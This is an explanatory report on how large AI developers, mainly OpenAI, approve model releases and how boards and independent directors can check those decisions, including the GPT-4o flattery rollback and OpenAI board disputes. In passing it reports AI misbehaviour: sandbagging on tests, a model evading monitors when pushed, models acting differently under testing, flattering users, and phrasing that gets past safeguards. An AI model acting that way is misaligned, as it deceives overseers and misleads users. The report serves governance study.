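# How large AI developers approve model releases, and what independent directors can do

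## What is a model release, and who can stop one?

An AI developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it, whether they are anyone with an internet connection or a few dozen chosen organizations. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new models several times a year. Before a major release, they test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, and whether it might escape its developer's control.

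The largest Western developers have each published a safety framework, a policy that sets the conditions a model and its safeguards must meet before release (the release criteria) and names the people who apply them. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users, restricting access and protecting it from theft. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists several features they share, including a timetable for testing, conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight. The details differ a good deal. An executive usually makes the final decision on the advice of staff, and companies vary in whether anyone outside management can delay or overrule that executive.

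### Forms of release

Developers can release a model to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (through an app or website), through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. The most important factors in the approval decision are how many people get access to the model and whether the developer keeps control of it.

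In a general release, anyone who signs up can use the model, but it runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. The developer can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten safeguards quickly or switch the model off. A limited release works the same way for fewer users. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the large jump in its capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work instead. By November the company was offering both a general and a limited release of the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. So the people approving a release often decide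 who gets which version, as well as whether to release the model at all.

A developer cannot fully withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down their copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence published that February, describes this as a real barrier to casual misusers. Takedowns don't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer cannot force a fix onto those copies, and their owners can remove the safeguards by training the model a little further or deleting the code that blocks harmful uses.

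A developer can withdraw a hosted model, by contrast. Anthropic had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). It could do this because the models ran on machines it could control. If it had published the weights, a directive could have stopped further distribution but little else.

Internal deployment, when a developer's own staff and systems use a model, is not a release but often comes before one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. It argues that developers will have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves, because such models could do the work of scarce AI researchers and rivals could not study or use them. A check that applies only at release would miss this internal use. *Internal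 Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal use shapes what a company builds next, yet is free of the public scrutiny that puts at least some pressure on the company after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has separate sets of precautions for research, internal deployment and release.

### From test results to a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps of an approval clearly enough to serve as an example, though other companies arrange them differently. OpenAI still used the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* applied it to a new model. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

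Suppose a developer with similar rules has trained a model, call it Heron, and plans to launch it in its app on a Tuesday.

Staff begin by running automated tests on a version of Heron that hardly ever refuses, to learn what a determined misuser could get out of it. If the developer meant to publish the weights, the testers should also retrain the model as an attacker might. Staff then compare the scores with levels fixed in advance and write a capabilities report on whether Heron has reached a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards. Suppose Heron does so well in biology that nobody can rule out that it has reached a threshold.

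An internal group reads the report. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of company leaders. The SAG can accept the finding or ask for more evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model or laboratory studies. It has to use judgment because test scores are not conclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may then behave differently, and that a search that finds no danger does not show that the danger is low. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

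Since Heron may have reached the threshold, staff also write a safeguards report. They list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, match each with the safeguards meant to prevent it, record how well those safeguards worked, and estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The internal group can then recommend release, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or propose different terms. For Heron, it might propose giving full biology answers only to verified laboratories.

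The recommendation goes to an executive, who decides and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf. At OpenAI this is the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, and that person may decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster" a launch. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European rules, the company must record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. If the risk is too high, the company holds the model back until further measures bring the risk down, so a refusal tends to delay a release rather than end it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, describes the same cycle of assessing the risk, adding safeguards and assessing again.

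Directors may also review the decision. At OpenAI, a board committee sees how the process works and can review decisions, and the board can reverse them, but the *Preparedness Framework* does not itself require a launch to wait for that review. The last step is the system card, the developer's published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish such findings with each frontier release. Outsiders normally see the reasoning, sometimes redacted, only after the company has acted on it.

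### Who holds which role

Managers, led by the chief executive, run a company from day to day. The board of directors oversees the business and appoints the chief executive, whom it can also dismiss. Some directors are also managers. An independent director is not a manager and has no tie to the company likely to bias their decisions, although stock exchanges and courts test for this in different ways. A board committee is a small group of directors assigned a particular job, such as checking the accounts or overseeing safety. The board decides what powers to give it.

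Shareholders own the company. They ordinarily elect the directors but do not vote on products. Trustees hold property or a power for the benefit of other people or a purpose. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake elect some of the directors through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Shareholders and trustees usually influence a launch through the directors they choose.

Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. They must inform themselves properly before they decide (the duty of care) and must not use their position for private gain (the duty of loyalty). American courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and with adequate information, so a board can usually approve a risky launch or delay it without breaching this duty.

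A nonprofit parent is an organization without owners that controls a business, typically by appointing its directors. The parent's own directors owe their duty to the parent's stated mission. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent of the company that sells ChatGPT.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs. Delaware law protects directors who give up some profit for safety but does not require them to do so. Only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue directors for failing to balance these interests properly.

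### Informed, consulted, approving, reversing

When a company writes that its directors "oversee" releases, it could mean any of several powers. The directors might have a right to be informed. They might have a right to be consulted, so that the executive must hear their view before deciding but need not follow it. They might have the power to approve releases beforehand, so that nothing goes out until they agree. Or they might have the power to reverse the executive's decision afterwards, in which case it stands until they do.

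The difference matters in Heron's case. On the Friday before Heron's planned Tuesday launch, an outside tester finds a way of phrasing questions that gets past the biology safeguards about one time in twenty. The engineers want two weeks to fix it. A competitor is launching on Thursday, and the chief executive judges the risk acceptable and keeps the Tuesday date. The independent directors would wait for the fix if the decision were theirs.

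If the directors have only a right to be informed, Heron launches on Tuesday. Depending on the rules about timing, they may learn of the flaw on Monday or in next month's board papers. They can ask hard questions either way. The stronger powers depend on this right, because directors who don't know about the flaw have no reason to use them.

If the directors have a right to be consulted, they get a conversation over the weekend and might win the argument. If they lose, Heron still launches on Tuesday, but there is a record that the chief executive went ahead against their advice. Some executives would hesitate to create such a record.

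If the directors have a power of approval, they can withhold consent and delay Heron's release for two weeks. They do not need to agree that the flaw is serious, because the launch is also delayed if they cannot meet or reach a majority. People worried about safety like this power because a launch cannot go ahead without the directors' agreement, and people who have to run a business object to it for the same reason.

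If directors can only reverse a release, the model stays available until they act. Say Heron is released on Tuesday, and the directors meet on Friday and order it withdrawn. The developer hosts the model, so it can end access that evening, but anybody could have tried the trick during those three days, and people keep any instructions they extracted. The decision to withdraw Heron is also harder after launch, because customers already rely on it and the developer has to explain the withdrawal publicly. If the developer had released Heron's weights on Tuesday, the order would remove the model from the developer's own servers but leave downloaded copies in use. Directors who can act only after launch therefore have almost no power over downloadable models.

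The board could also dismiss the chief executive, but that is a drastic way to settle a dispute over two weeks. Heron would also stay online until a successor or the board itself had it taken down.

Real arrangements mix these powers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a staff group advises, the chief executive or a delegate approves, a board committee receives information and reviews, and the full board can reverse the decision. A written policy can also call for approval by a body above management, even for internal deployment, as METR's template does. The template covers models that could more than double the speed of AI researchers' work, or that succeed half the time at machine-learning projects that take an expert eight hours or more. Before its own staff use such a model, the developer must argue in writing that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration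 in AI progress. Both a governance board and a third-party organization should approve the argument.

### Why anyone wants a check outside management

The people who decide on a launch tend to gain from an early one, which brings in revenue, raises the value of their shares and keeps them level with competitors, while most of the harm from a bad release would fall on strangers. The same people have a large say in how the risk is judged. OpenAI's leadership, for example, appoints the members and chair of the group that advises it on safety, and whether a model has crossed a threshold ultimately depends on overall judgment. Doubtful cases can therefore be decided in favor of launching even when everyone acts in good faith.

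Other industries often require an outside authority's approval before a product can be sold, as drug regulators do for medicines. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before they release a model. Independent directors are one group that could check these decisions. They have less at stake in any particular launch than the chief executive does, but most of what they know about the model comes from the people who want to launch it.

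## How does OpenAI decide whether a model is safe enough to release?

OpenAI applies the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025. In the Frontier Governance Framework it published for regulators, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026 the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but no new version had appeared by early December, so the 2025 text still governs releases. OpenAI wrote in that text that it expected to make another update before any of its models reached Critical, the highest risk level, but GPT-6 Astra reached that level before an update appeared.

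### Which risks count

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most everyday harms, such as scams and bad medical advice, fall far below that level, and OpenAI deals with them through other policies.

OpenAI makes an ability a Tracked Category, which it measures before every covered release, if the resulting risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the model to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe in the sense above. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must either be immediate or be impossible to stop in practice once it has begun.

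An epidemic that a terrorist started with a model's help would pass all five tests. Mass unemployment could easily do enough economic damage, but it would probably come slowly enough for governments to respond, so it would fail the last test. The measurability test is harder to defend, because a danger can be serious even if nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI partly makes up for this with Research Categories, abilities that it studies without setting thresholds. It lists five: acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately doing badly on tests ("sandbagging"), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

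That leaves three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

### High and Critical

Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger. A model that reaches Critical creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

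| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment attached, makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help. |
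| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. | The model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. |
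| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. | The model fully automates AI research. Evidence would be a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. |

OpenAI can release a model rated High, but it must first put safeguards in place, which vary by category. For biology, it must protect the model's weights against theft and have safeguards against misuse before release. For cybersecurity, the same requirements apply, and OpenAI must also guard against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before its own staff use the model on a large scale. For self-improvement, the only listed requirement at High is security against theft, so a model could greatly speed up OpenAI's research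 without triggering any new condition on how the company uses or sells it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the previous version barely mentioned. But it notes that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against them, and it expresses moderate worry about where OpenAI set that category's threshold. If a model fell just short of High in cybersecurity, OpenAI could use it widely in-house without those safeguards, however good it was at biology or AI research.

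For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. It committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards, and Astra tested that commitment in August 2026.

### From test scores to a finding

OpenAI applies this procedure to every frontier model it plans to release. The procedure also covers AI agents that substantially advance what such systems can do, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use them, and old models that OpenAI wants to offer on new terms, for instance by publishing their weights. A minor update must go through the procedure only if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in ability. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the procedure applies in unclear cases.

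For each automated test, OpenAI staff set a score in advance, which the company calls an "indicative threshold". The biology tests cover five stages of an attack, from having the idea and acquiring materials to releasing the agent. They include questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, and OpenAI also checks whether the model can use tools to order ingredients online.

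Automated tests are quick to repeat, which OpenAI wanted because it now releases models more often. But they measure stand-ins for the real danger, such as whether a model answers laboratory questions correctly rather than whether it can help a beginner grow a pathogen. The SAG can therefore ask for what OpenAI calls deep dives, which are expert or laboratory studies or an assessment by an outside organization. These take longer, and when the 2025 framework came out, there were reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). There has also been a dispute about who does this work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

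The SAG always uses "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so the scores in the Capabilities Report do not bind it. If a model stays under every indicative threshold, the SAG "may conclude" that the model is below High, but it does not have to.

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings in late 2025 show how much room for judgment this leaves. In one of its tests, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. Yet in its *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, OpenAI rated its next coding model below High in cybersecurity, while calling it very capable in that domain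 and predicting that models would cross the threshold soon. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. The framework provides no way to tell whether that was the right month, and a score of 76% can be consistent with either rating because capture-the-flag puzzles are easier than attacks on real companies.

For each safeguard in the Safeguards Report, staff choose a measure of how well it works and a level that measure should reach. To show that the safeguards protect against malicious users, staff can argue that the model won't give dangerous help even to people who try to trick it, that monitoring will catch misusers before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. The evidence might be how many fake accounts testers can open before anyone notices, or how quickly staff close a loophole after learning of it. To show that the safeguards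 protect against a misaligned model, staff can argue, for example, that it cannot act alone for long enough to do severe harm, or that it has no access to the systems it would need.

OpenAI adopted this two-report structure partly from Anthropic. The structure also lets staff reuse arguments. If a new model is only slightly better than the last one, most of the old Safeguards Report may still apply.

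To recommend release, the SAG must be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Otherwise, it can ask for more tests, or recommend better safeguards or a different kind of release. Its listed options do not include a flat refusal, and OpenAI asks it to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk.

### What "sufficiently minimize" means

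OpenAI doesn't attach a number to the phrase. It doesn't say how likely a catastrophe would have to be, or how often a safeguard would have to fail, to make a release unacceptable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what the phrase would mean in practice, and the 2025 text describes in much more detail what kinds of evidence staff should gather. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

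The objection seems right as far as the wording goes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI didn't say what rate would have been too low. Astra also had other safeguards, so the refusal rate was never meant to settle the matter alone. To check the conclusion, a reader would still need to know how much all the safeguards together should stop, and the framework sets no such standard.

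There are decent reasons for leaving out a pass mark. One set in April 2025 would have gone out of date quickly, because tests become too easy and attackers find new tricks. Staff might also train a model or tune its filters to pass a particular test without making anyone safer. And a precise limit on the probability of catastrophe would be hard to apply when nobody has ever observed such a catastrophe. But companies could respond to these problems by publishing a new standard before each release. OpenAI already asks its staff to set a level for each safeguard, so it could publish those levels with the results.

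### When a score is too close to call

Suppose the indicative threshold on one automated test is 50%, and Heron, the invented model that might help with biological weapons, solves 18 of the 40 tasks, or 45%. Has it stayed under the threshold?

Staff want to know how Heron would do on tasks of this kind in general, and the 40 tasks are only a sample. With a different 40, it might have solved 15 or 22. A standard way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range of success rates that fit the observed score reasonably well. For 18 out of 40, the usual formula (the Wilson interval) gives about 31% to 60%. The 50% threshold is well inside that range, so the result does not rule out that Heron has reached it. A model that could solve exactly half of all such tasks would get 18 or fewer out of 40 almost a third of the time.

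By this standard, staff could have ruled out 50% only if Heron had solved 13 or fewer of the 40 tasks. They could also use a longer test, but if Heron kept scoring 45%, they would need about 385 tasks to bring the top of the range below 50%. A test that long could cost a lot, because experts have to write and check each task, and a model may take hours to attempt some of them.

Sampling is also the simplest source of uncertainty in a test score. Someone might get a higher score out of Heron next month with better instructions or tools, so OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability. The model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag on tests without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI has not found that Astra does this unprompted. Under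 the framework, if sandbagging is a real possibility, staff are to find a way of testing that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability. A score can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have seen similar tasks in training.

OpenAI's framework does not specify a confidence level, so its text would allow the SAG to rate Heron below High because 45% is less than 50%. The company has often been more cautious in practice. It has treated a series of models as High in biology and applied the matching safeguards, without saying that they had definitely reached that level. It did the same for the three GPT-5.6 models in both biology and cybersecurity. It rated them below Critical in cybersecurity because in testing they could not carry out whole attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. For Astra, however, OpenAI announced in *Responding to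 the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability, and it began strengthening safeguards before it had a firm answer.

If OpenAI treated Heron as High, it would need to train the model to refuse more requests, build or adapt filters, pay people to investigate suspicious users, and test all of this before launch. Some vaccine researchers would have legitimate questions refused, or would have to prove who they are. Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimated that the system it introduced in August 2026 to watch its most capable models during development adds about 20% to the computing it monitors. A developer that already has safeguards from its last model would spend less, since it could reuse many of them.

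In return, OpenAI would have protection if Heron was over the threshold. It could also skip a long argument about whether the true success rate is 48% or 52%, a difference that hardly affects the danger. Suppose the extra safeguards cost $20 million and the harm they guard against would cost $200 billion, about the minimum in OpenAI's definition of severe economic harm. The safeguards would then be worth the money if they lowered the chance of that harm by one in 10,000. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so this calculation cannot decide a real case, but it shows why a careful developer wouldn't insist on proof before acting. However, the same calculation could justify almost any precaution, and at some point a developer has to accept evidence that a model is below a threshold.

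This kind of caution also makes the ratings less informative. If a company treats every new model as High in biology, outsiders can't tell a borderline model from one that far exceeds the threshold. As models improve, the rating will not prompt anyone to ask for stronger safeguards until a model reaches the next threshold, Critical, which may be much higher.

### If a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards

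OpenAI may lower its own requirements in response to a competitor. This marginal-risk clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and does not use comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It can then reduce the safeguards it requires in that area on three conditions:

1. It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
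2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 60%. An attacker can now use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter rules prevent less harm than before. Its honest customers are still wrongly refused at times and may leave for the rival. Defenders of such clauses can also argue that a company under this much pressure would probably relax its rules anyway, and that it is better to do so openly and with conditions.

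The first condition is hard to judge because OpenAI has not defined a "meaningful" increase. Suppose OpenAI lowers its own blocking rate to 80%. If an attacker makes one attempt on each model and the two attempts are independent, the chance of getting help from at least one model rises from 43% to 52%. The people who decide whether that increase is meaningful work for the company that would benefit from relaxing the rules. The true effect would also be harder to calculate than this, because real attackers can make many attempts and blocking rates vary a lot with the method of attack.

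Critics of marginal-risk reasoning also worry about a race to the bottom, in which each developer cites the others as a reason to relax its safeguards. OpenAI's third condition limits this by requiring OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival it cites. If every developer followed the same rule, none could use it to undercut the rival it cited. But they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer in the world, which may have made no promises at all. If that developer had published its model's weights, the others could keep citing that model indefinitely. The third condition also assumes that someone can rank two sets of safeguards, which is difficult if one company relies on refusals and the other on checking its customers' identities.

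When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI has to acknowledge publicly when it adjusts its required level of safeguards under the clause, but it is not clear that it would have to tell anyone if the SAG merely gave more weight to what rivals had already released. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI claimed that its safeguards were sufficient in themselves and did not rely on a comparison with rivals.

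### What changed from the 2023 version

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, as a beta, on December 18, 2023. It had four risk categories (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy) and four risk levels, from Low to Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place.

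Under both that rule and the present one, OpenAI can release a model with High underlying ability if the safeguards are good enough, though the earlier rule sounds stricter. The two versions differ in how staff show that the safeguards are good enough. Under the 2023 rules, they could rerun the dangerous-ability tests on the safeguarded model and show that its score had dropped. In 2025 OpenAI called this approach flawed. A model that refuses forty test questions scores zero, but it may still answer them when a determined person rephrases them. The separate Safeguards Report was meant to fix this problem, and it is probably the best change in the new version.

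OpenAI also gave less priority to safety drills and dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no practical part in its work. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to the Research Categories because nobody can study them fully without classified information. It split up the model autonomy category and kept one part of it, self-improvement, as a Tracked Category.

The most disputed change was removing persuasion. In 2023, a model would have reached Critical in this category if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued in 2025 that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the solutions had to come from society as a whole. It would instead rely on its rules against political manipulation and on investigations of people who misuse its products. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework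 2.0*, accepted that society would have to do part of the work but did not think this let OpenAI "off the hook". The ability described in the 2023 threshold could clearly do severe damage, for example if someone used it on the staff of a weapons laboratory. OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a Research Category, as it did with other abilities that failed the five tests. Because OpenAI removed it from both lists, no level of persuasive ability would require the SAG to consider the subject before a release.

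### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Ten days after the new framework came out, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered people. It praised bad ideas, agreed with users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Three days later, on April 28, OpenAI started to withdraw it. This account follows the company's postmortem from that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which explained what had gone wrong.

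The fault came from training. OpenAI had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional signal of which answers were good, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The new signal weakened the one that had limited flattery, and several other changes in the same update may have added to the effect.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before launch. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new model while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. None of the pre-launch tests measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal this fault because people enjoy flattery, and the test in effect measured whether they enjoyed the model.

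Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, warned that this model's behavior felt slightly off, though they did not specifically report flattery. The company relied instead on two sets of favorable numbers, mainly because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI withdrew the model fairly quickly, which it could do because it hosted the model. It noticed the problem over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. But for several days a very large number of people had been talking to a model inclined to agree with them, and some had asked it for advice about their health or relationships.

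No part of the framework applied to this harm. The update had no plausible chance of reaching a High threshold in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, and flattering individual users would not have met the definition of severe harm. Keeping the persuasion category would probably not have helped either, because its thresholds concerned models that could change people's minds, and this model mostly agreed with what people already thought.

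In response, OpenAI said it would treat behavioral problems, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely or when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try new models early and comment on them. It would announce even minor updates. It had said little about this one beforehand because it expected the changes to be subtle.

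The new rule gives testers' impressions more weight than they had in April, but someone still has to decide how strong a tester's concern must be to stop a launch. OpenAI changes its models too often to let any uneasy tester block an update. It made these promises in a blog post, outside the *Preparedness Framework*, so they do not require a Capabilities Report, a Safeguards Report or a recommendation from the SAG.

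## What did OpenAI's board know about its releases from 2022 to 2024?

Three people who sat on OpenAI's board in 2022 have said that nobody told the directors about ChatGPT before it launched. Over the next year, several directors came to believe that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was giving them false information about safety reviews. They fired him in November 2023, and he was back within days. Altman denies lying to them.

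Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying its charitable purpose. Former directors and executives testified under oath about events previously known mainly from interviews and anonymous sources. Few of them were neutral. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Ilya Sutskever, a former director and chief scientist of OpenAI, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, have since founded their own AI companies.

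The directors ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out in 2023 that they had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive and, under OpenAI's charter, to halt the company's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. But they had no settled role in approving a launch. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the directors informed, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

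### ChatGPT

Altman did tell the board about some plans early. On October 1, 2022, he emailed the directors that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He hoped to do it soon, before the rival developer Stability or someone else did, and said the board would discuss OpenAI's open-source strategy further at its next meeting. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public through the lawsuit.

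OpenAI launched ChatGPT two months later, on November 30. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had joined the board in 2021, said in a May 2024 interview that the directors had no advance notice and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". The transcript is in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She repeated the claim under oath in 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Toner had seen screenshots of the product and was not surprised that nobody had told her. The other accounts make clear that Toner meant the original ChatGPT, not GPT-4, although one court report, by Local News Matters (2026), calls the product "ChatGPT-4".

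Zilis supported her account, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. McCauley also complained that Altman had not told the board about the decision, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

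Altman has replied that ChatGPT was a low-key research release and that he had discussed a release plan with the board. He also noted that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had already been available for about eight months. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* compares his answer with her claims. Both accounts could be true if the directors had discussed a general plan for releasing models but didn't know that OpenAI was about to release a chatbot.

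Software developers could already build products on GPT-3.5, and hardly anyone at OpenAI expected the chatbot to become so popular. That is a reasonable defense of the launch but a weaker answer to the complaint about oversight. Offering a model free to anyone who signs up can create risks that offering it to developers does not, and the directors had no chance to ask about them. Still, none of the three has said that the board would have stopped ChatGPT if it had known.

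### GPT-4 and the test in India

By then OpenAI had a much stronger model, GPT-4. It had given at least one outside customer access in August 2022, as that customer recalls in Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint committee of OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, was supposed to approve GPT-4 before it was released more widely. According to a 2023 Microsoft policy statement, the two companies had set up the DSB's procedures in 2021 and had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product.

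In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors, according to Keach Hagey's investigation for the *Wall Street Journal*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes the investigation, and thezvi's *OpenAI #12* calls it by far the best-researched account of the affair. Long before Hagey's investigation, Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* reported evidence that Microsoft had tried out its Bing chatbot in India and run into serious problems.

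Toner confirmed at trial that she had learned Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the DSB's approval, though she did not say that it had harmed anyone. Microsoft's 2023 statement lists GPT-4 among the models that went through the review. That doesn't contradict her, because the DSB could have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before its public launch in March 2023.

Microsoft employees skipped the review, so the directors' complaint against Altman was that he had not told them about it. How serious that was depends partly on when he found out. OpenAI's directors had no authority over Microsoft's staff. They could only press Altman to enforce the agreement between the two companies, and they couldn't do that until they knew someone had broken it.

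Hagey also reported that, in the same winter, Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later found it had approved only one. If that is right, the board was worse off than if Altman had told it nothing, because directors who believe a review has taken place have no reason to ask for one.

Toner made the same complaint more generally in 2024. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change. In court, she said the DSB's methods became "less slapdash" over time.

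### GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. Toner testified that the company released it without a DSB review and that Altman had told the directors it didn't need one.

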